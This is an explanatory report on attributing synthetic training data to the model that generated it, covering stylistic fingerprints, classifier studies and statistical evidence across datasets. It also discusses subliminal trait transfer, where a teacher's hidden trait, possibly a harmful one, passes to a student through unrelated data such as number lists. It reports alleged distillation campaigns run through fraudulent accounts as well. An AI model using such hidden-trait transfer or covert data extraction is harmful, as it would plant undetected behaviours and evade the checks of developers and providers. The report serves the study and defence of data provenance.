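# Identifying the generator of synthetic training data and its effect on trait transfer

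## Synthetic data, generators and traits

Synthetic training data is material produced by one model and used to train another. For language models, it is mostly text, such as answers to questions, worked solutions, code and dialogues. This text is cheap, and developers can generate it in whatever form the training requires. The risk is that the model trained on it can pick up the first model's habits along with the intended skill. There is often no reliable record of which model wrote the text.

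This raises the questions of whether anyone can tell which model wrote an unlabelled text, and whether combining the outputs of several models makes a trait that only one of them has less likely to be passed on. A *trait* is a behavioural tendency of a model, which may be harmless, such as a favourite animal, or serious, such as a readiness to give dangerous advice. A *generator* is the model that produced a piece of data, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompt and sampling settings. When a second model trains on the generator's outputs, the generator is the *teacher* and the second model is the *student*.

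### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

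A setting called temperature, written τ, sharpens or flattens the odds. If u(v) is the score of token v, then

p(v) = exp(u(v)/τ) / Σ exp(u(w)/τ),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. At τ = 1 this gives the figures above. At τ = 0.5 "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" falls to 0.02, and at τ = 0.1 "all" has 0.95 and the output is close to fixed. The same weights at two temperatures therefore write text with different statistics, which is why the sampling settings count as part of the generator.

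One can infer a good deal about a model's probabilities from a thousand continuations, but almost nothing from one. A model with the probabilities above will write "all" about 440 times in a thousand, while another might do so 380 times. Both sets of continuations would be ordinary English. Such differences in frequency form a *fingerprint*, an unplanned statistical regularity that helps to distinguish one model's outputs from another's.

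The odds also depend on the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. It may just set a role ("You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant") or run to many pages. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting changes only the context, and therefore the model's computation, while the weights stay the same.

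### Fine-tuning, LoRA and distillation

Training changes the weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text. At each position the training software computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the penalty is 0.82 if that token was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average penalty. *Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure on a much smaller dataset, typically requests paired with the responses the developer wants. The *base model* is the set of weights from which a teacher or student starts before the fine-tuning or prompting under study. In many experiments it is a finished chat model rather than one fresh from pretraining.

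Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter has 65,536. Keeping r small limits the kinds of change that training can make, which matters for trait transfer. *Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait through data whose content has no meaningful relation to it. In the experiments of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it occurred only under low-rank training.

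*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Some forms use the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each step, but someone who has only bought or downloaded the teacher's text must train on the tokens the teacher sampled. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) formally define this second version in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. The developer collects the teacher's responses to a set of questions and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs. The same developer or someone else may then train the student further before anyone outside sees it.

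A student trained on sampled text learns more than the text's content. In a given context, the teacher assigns token v probability T(v) and the student assigns it S(v). Averaged over many samples, the student's loss in that context is −Σ T(v) log S(v), which is smallest when S equals T for every token. Training therefore pulls the student towards all of the teacher's probabilities, including those that have no bearing on whether the answer is good. T also depends on the teacher's system prompt, which the dataset usually omits, so the student learns to write as the prompted teacher did without seeing the prompt.

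However, the formula covers only contexts like those in the dataset. It doesn't predict what a student will generate about animals after training on lists of numbers, and trait transfer is surprising because it occurs between such different contexts.

### Why the generator is often unknown

Fine-tuning data tends to come from many sources. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory that buys instruction data from several vendors, licenses specialist text from partners and accepts datasets from independent contributors. Any of these suppliers may have used one model or several. Often nobody records which model wrote which line, and any record is easily lost if somebody merges the files, removes duplicates and reposts the result under a new name. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey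 of work on medical text, reports that results depend on the exact generator, prompt, temperature and filtering, yet few studies describe these in enough detail for others to reconstruct them.

A dataset's record of its generator can also be wrong. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to commercial models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints tested at three of the services, 45.83% failed a check of the model's fingerprint. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and around 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and they make no claim about which models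 are behind the other 14 services. Still, a researcher who built a dataset through one of the failing endpoints could name the wrong generator in good faith.

Model-written text can also enter training data by accident. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that it did not deliberately put synthetic data into its V3 base model, but that some of the web pages it used contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told referees that its later reasoning model, R1, had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that R1's base model would have absorbed whatever AI text was already online.

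Developers sometimes have a motive to hide distillation, since the large providers forbid the use of their outputs to train competing models. The best-supported cases are those acknowledged by someone at the company that trained on the outputs. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in court in the spring of 2026 that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. OLMo 2 is an open example. Jang and colleagues note that its fine-tuning data included responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

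Accusations are more common than admissions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Later that year Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba, which denied wrongdoing. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* reports that nobody had independently verified the allegations. Anthropic attributed the three earlier campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. A third party who finds the same exchanges in a dataset has only the text, which may have been altered. In a letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described pipelines that combine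 synthetic generation with large-scale cleaning and further rounds of training.

### Four levels of identity

"Which model wrote this?" can call for answers of very different precision.

| Level | Two texts match at this level if they come from | A difference that the level ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | one developer's line of models | GPT-4o against GPT-4.1 nano |
| Release | one named version | a silent update behind an unchanged name |
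| Exact checkpoint | the same weights, number for number | a neutral system prompt against an unusual one |
| Checkpoint plus system prompt | the same weights under the same instructions | temperature 0.5 against temperature 1 |

Strictly, the generator is the fourth level plus the sampling settings. Family is the loosest level, and a model's family is sometimes ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, started from the weights of a model in Alibaba's Qwen family and was trained on text from DeepSeek's R1.

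Whether a label names a model family or a single release matters in practice. When Anthropic released a new Claude model in the middle of MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If the account is right, "Claude" is the correct label for the whole collection, and the name of any single release is wrong for part of it. Jang and colleagues also warn that text from successive releases may be too similar for any method to separate reliably, so a method that identifies the family can still fail to identify the release.

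It is harder to decide whether a model counts as one generator or two when only its prompt changes. For example, one checkpoint might write lists of numbers under a neutral prompt, then write more lists when prompted to love owls. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) used nearly this pair, with no system prompt instead of a neutral one, and found that students trained on the owl-prompted model's lists developed a marked preference for owls.

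The same product wrote both sets of lists, so a provider checking whether somebody broke its terms of service would count one generator. So would anyone asking whether teacher and student started from the same weights. But a developer who wants to know whether the lists will alter a student's favourite animal has to count two, because one set alters it and the other serves as the control. An attribution method that returned the correct checkpoint for both sets would not help that developer, because both came from the same checkpoint. If the preference had come from fine-tuning, which Cloud and colleagues also used to make teachers, the two sets would come from different checkpoints and the third level would be enough to separate them.

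### The argument that links the two questions

Attribution and trait transfer have largely separate literatures, and recognising a generator is different from showing that its traits transfer. The practical hope connecting them is that, if a generator can be identified and its traits transfer through its data, knowing the generator should help to limit those traits. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which deals with synthetic speech, distinguishes how each synthetic item was produced from how it affected a model. Claims about the effect become ambiguous once the record of how the item was produced has been discarded.

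Spelled out, the hope rests on three premises.

1. **Identifiable.** From a dataset, or from a student that trained on it, one can name the generator with useful accuracy when no label survives.
2. **Informative about traits.** Knowing the generator tells one something about which traits its data will pass on to a given student.
3. **Usable to reduce transfer.** A developer who knows which data came from which generator can use that knowledge to lower the transfer of unwanted traits while keeping the skills the data was meant to teach.

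The first premise requires identifying which model wrote the text, not only detecting that a model wrote it. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests whether a classifier or even a chart derives from model-written data, but a positive result does not rule out any candidate generator.

The third premise is less demanding than it looks in one way, because the developer only needs to sort the examples correctly by source, not name the models that wrote them. Narang and colleagues train a separate teacher on each source's data and build new training text from what the teachers agree on. They assume the developer knows which examples came from which source, as would be the case with contracted vendors. The premise is more demanding in another way, because this method has to weaken traits more than *pooling* does, which means training one student on all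 the data together regardless of source. Pooling requires no attribution, so the labels would add nothing if it weakened traits just as well.

Each premise can hold without the others. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) similarly separates two related problems. Its experiments on financial-risk text first measure how well a passage's source can be identified, then test whether source information helps in choosing data for repeated rounds of training. The paper concludes that finding where data came from and finding which data are useful are different problems.

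Both premises must also hold at the same level of identity, such as the model family or the system prompt. If a method can identify only the model family, but the trait is specified in a system prompt, then the first premise is true of families and the second of prompts, so no conclusion about limiting the trait follows from them.

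## What makes a model's text recognisable

### Fingerprints, watermarks, detectors and traits

Take a fixed set of prompts and two generators, A and B. Each gives every possible text x a probability, P_A(x) or P_B(x). If the two always agree, no method can tell the generators apart from their text. Any systematic difference between them is a fingerprint, and its size is the total variation distance

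TV = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)|,

which runs from 0 for identical generators to 1 for generators that never write the same text. Given one text that is equally likely to have come from A or B, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + ½TV. In the earlier example, one model continued "So long and thanks for" with "all" 44% of the time and another did so 38% of the time. If the second model shares out the missing 6% among the other three words, TV is 0.06 and a guess based on one token is right 53% of the time. A long answer contains hundreds of such choices, so small differences add up.

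Researchers cannot sum over every possible text, so they train a classifier on samples from each model and measure how often it correctly identifies the source of new text. Accuracy reliably above chance shows that a fingerprint exists, but accuracy at chance is weaker evidence that none exists, because a better classifier or more samples might have succeeded.

A watermark is also a statistical regularity, but the provider adds it deliberately, usually by changing how the software picks tokens, and knows what to test for. Fingerprints, which *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) calls "natural", arise in ordinary training without anyone designing them, so anyone who wants to use them has to learn them from examples.

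Identifying which model wrote a text also differs from detecting whether a human or a machine wrote it, which treats all models as one class. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, trained detectors to separate machine text from human text. The detectors did as well on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but they missed far more machine text when it came from a model they hadn't been trained on. They had apparently learned patterns specific to particular models more than any general mark of machine writing.

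A model's traits need not show in the features that identify its text. GPT-4o, for example, often begins an answer with "certainly", which helps identify it but does not matter to anyone training on its text. Conversely, a model that gives dangerous medical advice could write recipes with the same word frequencies as a harmless version of the model.

### Telling five chat models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested three groups of models. The first was five chat models accessed through their developers' services: GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The second was the "instruct" versions, fine-tuned to follow instructions, of four smaller open models: Llama3.1-8b, Gemma2-9b, Qwen2.5-7b and Mistral-v3-7b. The third was the same four models as they came out of pretraining.

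Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 texts from each model, using the same prompts for every model in a group. The chat and instruct models answered requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and the pretrained models continued passages from web pages. To classify the texts, they fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, on 10,000 texts per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. It identified the right chat model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Its accuracy was 96.3% on the instruct models and 87.3% on the pretrained ones, compared with 25% by chance for both.

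The result holds across different sets of prompts. Classifiers trained on instruct models' answers to one prompt collection scored between 88% and 99% on answers to three others. Asking the models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%. For the chat and instruct models, the first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, and accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens.

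Sampling settings were much harder to recover. Sun and colleagues generated answers from one model, Llama3.1-8b, in four ways: always taking the most probable token, sampling from the full probability distribution, and sampling from two kinds of shortened list of likely tokens. Classifiers distinguishing between two of these methods were 50.0% to 59.6% accurate, where chance was 50%. When the task was to identify which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had been used, accuracy was 37.9%, where chance was 20%. That is nearly twice the chance rate, though Sun and colleagues call it only marginally better than chance.

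The signal is probably so faint because changing the temperature τ does not change how the tokens rank at each step. It changes how often the model samples a token other than the most likely one, and a single answer gives little evidence of that.

These experiments tested whether a classifier could identify the model that wrote a text, not the instructions the model had received. The classifier's success despite added instructions suggests that text can carry strong evidence of the model's weights while revealing little about its system prompt.

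### What survives editing

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version to find out which features make a model's text recognisable. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What the classifier was given | Chat models (chance 20) | Instruct models (chance 25) | Pretrained models (chance 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
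| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| Formatting only, all words masked | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument but keeps the vocabulary, so the remaining 88.9% accuracy must come from how often each word occurs. A much simpler classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and two-word phrase, reached 85.5% on the chat models. Its most useful words and phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Even the most common words helped, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Shuffling the letters also destroys the words, leaving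 only letter counts, which are almost identical across models.

Layout is a second source of identifying information, which partly overlaps with the first. With every word masked, the pattern of headings, bold type and lists still identified the chat models 73.1% of the time. The figure for pretrained models was only 38.5%, probably because they mostly write plain text. Chat models therefore seem to get their formatting habits from the fine-tuning that follows pretraining.

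The rewriting tests are harder to interpret. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased, translated or summarised every answer, and accuracy for the chat and instruct models stayed above 90% except on summaries. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. The paraphrases are weak evidence for this because they can keep many of the original words. The translations are better evidence because they keep hardly any of the English wording, but they still preserve the length of the answer and the order of its points. "Meaning" here therefore has to include how much a model covers and how it arranges it. One-paragraph summaries remove most of that too, and accuracy on them falls to 58.1%.

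Image captions are similarly recognisable. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude-3.5-Sonnet, Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o describe 10,000 images, and a classifier identified the captioning model with 99.7% accuracy. Shuffling the words barely changed the accuracy, but shuffling the letters reduced it to 34.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. With only keywords from the captions, accuracy was still 92.9%. The models described the same images, so part of the fingerprint must be in which details each one mentioned, though the keywords also kept some of its vocabulary.

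The word "semantic" needs care, because an embedding meant to represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers can evidently pick up style too. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, October 2026) compared several kinds of evidence on eight models from different families, with chance at 12.5%. Features of layout and length identified the model with 52.4% accuracy, word and character frequencies with 80.1%, and a general-purpose embedding with 66.0%. At one stage of the study's editing, the only further change was to put the text in lower case and delete punctuation, symbols and emojis. That hardly alters what a text means, yet the embedding's accuracy fell from 56.2% to 50.9%.

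Their harshest treatment combined a full paraphrase with removing the opening and closing words, the formatting and the punctuation. A classifier using all the features then identified the model 55.9% of the time, down from 81.4%, so editing weakens a fingerprint without erasing it. The figures from Sun and colleagues are probably optimistic for an investigator who doesn't know how a dataset was edited, because their classifiers learned from thousands of examples of each edit.

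### Parts of speech and family likeness

McGovern and colleagues counted short runs of words, characters and parts of speech, features borrowed from research on human authorship. They gave the counts to a classifier built from many small decision trees. On essays by people, ChatGPT and Claude, its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1) was 0.936 for ChatGPT, 0.920 for Claude and 0.877 for the human writers. The texts were about 300 to 500 words long, and McGovern and colleagues warn that shorter ones may give too little signal.

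Part-of-speech frequencies carry little information about a text's subject, which makes them useful for comparing models. When McGovern and colleagues plotted them, LLaMA models of different sizes had nearly the same profile. Models from BigScience, an open research collaboration, differed markedly from one another, so models in the same family tend to have similar profiles but do not always. In the 2025 published version of their paper, McGovern and colleagues report that a detector trained on one model's text easily recognises text from the same family but has difficulty recognising text from an unrelated model.

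This similarity makes it harder to identify the exact model. Sun and colleagues' accuracy fell to 59.8% when they tried to distinguish four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is 25%. Modarres and colleagues distinguished pairs of Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The hardest pair was two sizes of Llama 3.1, while pairs from different generations were often easier.

They also tested much smaller changes to a model. After training a LoRA adapter on mathematics problems, they added it to the base model at several strengths, from 5% to 100% of the learned change. The stronger the adapter, the easier it was to tell the adapted model from the original. For Llama, however, accuracy at telling neighbouring strengths apart stayed close to chance in most settings. Two checkpoints can therefore have different weights and still write text that these methods cannot distinguish.

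Models from different companies can also write alike. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers with one model left out, then gave them that model's answers. The classifiers assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. This result measures resemblance and is not evidence of distillation, even though Musk has admitted that xAI distilled OpenAI's models and students can inherit part of a teacher's fingerprint. The classifiers had no option to abstain, and they also assigned most of Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT.

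### What causes fingerprints

Models from different developers differ in data, size, training settings and later fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences by removing them one at a time. They started with six public pretrained models of about seven billion weights each, and gave each model the first 50 characters of a million web pages to continue. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pieces scored 49.2% at identifying which model wrote a text, compared with 16.7% by chance. A fine-tuned language model, which could also use word order and context, scored 85.0%.

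Some of the most useful tokens pointed directly to the training data. Text from Qwen2 contained fragments of Chinese characters, and text from Sarashina2 contained strings such as "XXXX", which web pages often use to mask telephone numbers and e-mail addresses. A language model learns to imitate its training text, so different data should produce different fingerprints. The way developers clean the data apparently affects the fingerprint too.

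Suzuki and colleagues then trained their own models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. The table shows how accurately the classifiers distinguished between the three models in each group, where guessing would give 33.3%.

| What differed between the three models | Word frequencies only | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion weights) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) | 39.4% | 49.4% |
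| Weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed (initial weights and data order together) | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

Every figure is above chance, so models trained on identical data can still be told apart. The figure for learning rate may partly reflect differences in model quality, because the model with the lowest learning rate did worse than the others on most tests of common-sense reasoning. That explanation doesn't apply to the random seed, which changes nothing a developer would normally consider a design choice.

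The seed controls both the initial weights and the order in which the model reads the data. Word frequencies separated models that differed only in data order about as well as models that differed in both, and better than models that differed only in initial weights. Order matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so reading the same documents in a different order produces different updates. The initial weights seem to matter less for word frequencies, though 38.0% is still above chance.

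To see whether these differences last, Suzuki and colleagues trained further models on one trillion tokens, testing them after 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 billion tokens and again at the end. In the models that differed only in data order, classification accuracy declined over the course of training. One would expect this because the data the models have read increasingly overlaps. Suppose two models read the same trillion tokens once each, in independent random orders. After 10 billion tokens, each has read 1% of the corpus, and only about 1% of what one has read has also been read by the other, so they are in effect trained on different data. The overlap is about half at the midpoint and complete at the end, when any remaining difference comes from the order in which they read the tokens.

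Accuracy also declined for the models that differed only in their initial weights. Overlap cannot explain this decline, because these models had been trained on the same documents at every checkpoint. The more likely reason is that the training loss pushes both models toward the same next-token frequencies, whatever their initial weights, so their texts become more similar as they approach those frequencies.

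Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the effects of initialisation last throughout training. They fed random strings of tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked as the likeliest continuation. In a model with 1.2 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one seed produced the same top token for up to 10.2% of the strings, and another seed favoured a different token. According to Li and colleagues, these preferences persist through training strongly enough to distinguish models that differ only in their seed. But the initial bias varied a good deal with architecture. In a small LLaMA-style model, no token ranked first for more than 0.09% of the strings, and the favoured token changed with the length of the string.

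The two findings can both be true. Training on ordinary text puts strong pressure on a model's predictions about ordinary text but very little on its response to random tokens, so a trace of the initial weights could remain in that response. Looking for that trace requires querying the model, so the evidence from Suzuki and colleagues is more relevant to someone who has only a dataset of normal answers.

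Fine-tuning adds further differences. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on the same instruction data in different orders, their classifiers could tell the copies apart with about 40% accuracy, against 33.3% by chance. Heavier fine-tuning can change a fingerprint much more. Sun and colleagues distinguished the pretrained and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7b 96.8% of the time, even though the instruct version was made from the pretrained one. For practical attribution, then, differences in data and fine-tuning between developers matter far more than the seed, whose effect is real but so weak that a single text would rarely be enough to identify the model.

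### Single answers and lists of numbers

Most of this evidence comes from prose, where a model makes hundreds of choices. The best-known experiments on trait transfer use lists of numbers, which have no headings, transitions or opening phrases. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reduced the output further, to a single word or number. It tested 165 models in four languages on ten tasks, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or a random animal. For most models, each question was repeated 30 times at temperature 1.

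The answers were much more predictable than random choices. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, and a uniform choice among 100 numbers has an entropy of 6.64 bits. The median across all tasks and models was 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss. In the English version of the 1-to-100 task, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

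Bruckner compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of the same model's answers to a question and 0.489 between different models. He then assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, based on the average divergence over all the questions, and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Further training could make a model less like its family. For example, an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

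A single answer would not have been enough, since Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o both answer 42. Bruckner could measure how often each answer appeared because he chose the question and asked it repeatedly. He also tested whether a service was running the model it claimed to run, setting the threshold so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common. The error rate was 23.3% with one question in one language, 10.6% with eight question-language combinations and 7.3% with all forty. A dataset usually contains one answer to each of many different prompts, so an investigator has to pool evidence across many documents.

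The answers to Bruckner's questions can also be both fingerprint and trait. A model's favourite colour is a trivial trait, and how often it gives each answer helps to identify it. In the owl-prompted teacher's lists, fingerprint and trait are separate, since the numbers may identify the model but a reader could not see its preference for owls in them.

Bruckner's experiment doesn't settle whether lists of numbers carry a usable fingerprint. The next number in a list depends on the numbers before it and on any examples in the prompt, so the odds for a single-number answer may not apply. His result does make a fingerprint plausible, because a model with such uneven odds for one number is unlikely to write thousands of lists without any regularity.

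A model is also harder to identify when the task fixes the content of its answer, which is a separate obstacle from a short format. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It picked the correct model out of eight for 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, and for 87.8% of creative pieces. Accuracy was 35.9% for rewriting a given text and 39.4% for combining given sources. In those tasks the prompt supplies most of the content, so the models have less room to differ. A request for arbitrary numbers restricts the format but lets the model choose the numbers, so the answer may be easier to trace to its model than a paraphrase several times as long.

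### Are newer models harder to tell apart?

Fingerprints could plausibly fade as developers train on similar data and on one another's outputs. Modarres and colleagues compared eight models, including several newer than any in the earlier tests, such as Llama-4 Maverick, Gemma-4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their best ordinary result was 81.4%, well below the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues reported.

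Differences in method could explain most of that gap. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a large classifier on 10,000 texts per model and had five candidates. Modarres and colleagues used 799 prompts in all, a simple classifier and eight candidates. The closest comparison is between the simple word-frequency classifiers in the two studies, which scored 85.5% in the first and 80.1% in the second. These scores don't show whether models are converging, because the newer study had more candidates, less than a tenth of the training text and different prompts. Detecting a trend would require running the same test on successive releases. Several of the eight candidates are their developers' smaller models, and the largest systems might behave differently.

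## Naming the generator of an unlabelled dataset

Unlike Bruckner, someone who finds an unlabelled dataset cannot question its generator, but they usually have thousands of its texts. *Blind attribution* means naming the generator from those texts alone, without metadata, a watermark or the provider's help. Differences too faint to identify the author of one document can add up to strong evidence over a whole dataset, but the investigator's errors can add up in the same way.

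### From a list of candidates to a decision

The investigator starts by listing candidate generators. They can rule out models released after the dataset was created, and information about the supplier may shorten the list further. The answer can be no more specific than the list, so a list of model families can't identify a particular release.

The next step is to collect reference outputs from every candidate, preferably on the dataset's own prompts or close imitations of them. If one model's reference texts are recipes and another's are legal advice, a classifier can separate them perfectly without learning anything about either model. The sampling settings should match too. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Munir, Batool and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier that told apart four early language models with 96% accuracy on texts of 40 to 100 words. Accuracy fell to 77% when the GPT-2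 texts were sampled at a temperature of 0.1 for training and 1 for testing.

The source of the reference outputs also matters. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that offered the same model under the same name. In 10 of the pairs, the two services' answers differed as much as answers from different models do.

The investigator then has to score each text against each candidate. One option is to train a classifier on the reference outputs, as Sun and colleagues did. Another is to estimate how probable the text would be if each candidate had written it. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Who's Behind the Text?*, with a system called ATLAS. They froze the weights of one pretrained model and trained a separate small adapter on texts from each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. ATLAS computes the probability of every token under each adapter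 and favours the family whose adapter predicts the text best. It also caps each token's influence so that a few odd words don't decide the result. In one comparison, the cap raised accuracy on later releases from 78.2% to 82.8%.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 20. Both systems learned only from the oldest of four releases in each family.

| Texts used for testing | Ko and colleagues | Classifier of Sun and colleagues |
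|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and releases as in training | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| New subjects and a persona in the system prompt | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Later releases | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| New subjects, a persona and later releases | 74.3 | 65.3 |

The last row is closer to what an investigator faces than the first, where the problem looks solved. A large collection of reference texts is not essential, however. ATLAS still scored 80.1% on later releases with only 1,000 texts per family.

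The remaining step is calibration, which means measuring how often a score of a given size points to the wrong generator. The investigator can hold back some reference outputs, assemble them into mock datasets that resemble the real one, and run the full procedure on them. The results show how high a score must be before the named generator can be trusted. If the real dataset's score is lower than that, the right response is *abstention*, which means naming no candidate.

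### Adding up evidence across documents

Suppose the candidates are A and B and the dataset consists of documents x₁ to xₙ. If the documents are independent, the evidence for A over B is the sum of their log-likelihood ratios:

L = Σ log [P_A(xᵢ) / P_B(xᵢ)].

With natural logarithms, L is in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.72. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds afterwards are e^L to 1.

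If A wrote the dataset and each document supplies 0.1 nats of evidence on average, one document moves the odds from even to about 1.1 to 1. A hundred independent documents supply 10 nats on average, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. The total varies from one sample of documents to another, but if the ratios roughly follow a bell curve, a guess is right 59% of the time with one document and 99% with a hundred.

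The accuracy of those odds depends on the independence assumption, but some kinds of dependence do no harm. Each token in a document depends on the ones before it, yet Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) prove in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* that the error rates of their tests fall exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof relies on the model's exact probability for each token, which already takes the earlier tokens into account. Similarly, an investigator who knew the exact probability of every answer given its full prompt could safely add up the ratios for separately sampled answers, however similar the prompts were.

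In practice, the system prompt is missing and the scores are approximations, so documents made from the same template tend to share the same scoring errors. If a request for "three tips" makes A write in a way that the scoring method associates with B, the same error will occur in every document that used the request, and the errors will add up instead of cancelling out. In some datasets, documents also depend on one another directly, because many came from a single response or because the generator saw earlier ones as examples.

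Suppose the hundred documents came from ten templates, with ten documents each. If all ten documents from a template carried the same evidence, the total would be only ten documents' worth, or 1 nat, and the odds would be 2.7 to 1. If their log-likelihood ratios had a correlation of 0.5 within each template, the bell-curve approximation divides the total by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. That leaves 1.8 nats, or odds of about 6 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 from the simple sum.

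An investigator can allow for this by building the mock datasets from the same templates and treating each template, not each document, as the unit of evidence. These steps don't help with an error that affects the whole dataset, such as one caused by an unknown system prompt.

Experiments on tracing models also suggest that collecting more responses may not make identification more reliable, because a majority vote only removes errors that differ from one response to the next. In *Matching Pairs*, Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023) tried to match ten fine-tuned models to their base models by classifying each response and taking a majority vote. Their best method got eight right. When they gave a simpler version between 150 and 10,000 prompts, the number of correct matches rose and fell between one and six, and it was four with the most prompts.

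### When the true generator is not on the list

*Closed-set attribution* assumes that the true generator is one of the candidates, while *open-set attribution* allows that it may not be. A closed-set classifier's probabilities for the candidates must add up to one, so if the candidates are models A and B but model C wrote the text, the classifier will still pick A or B.

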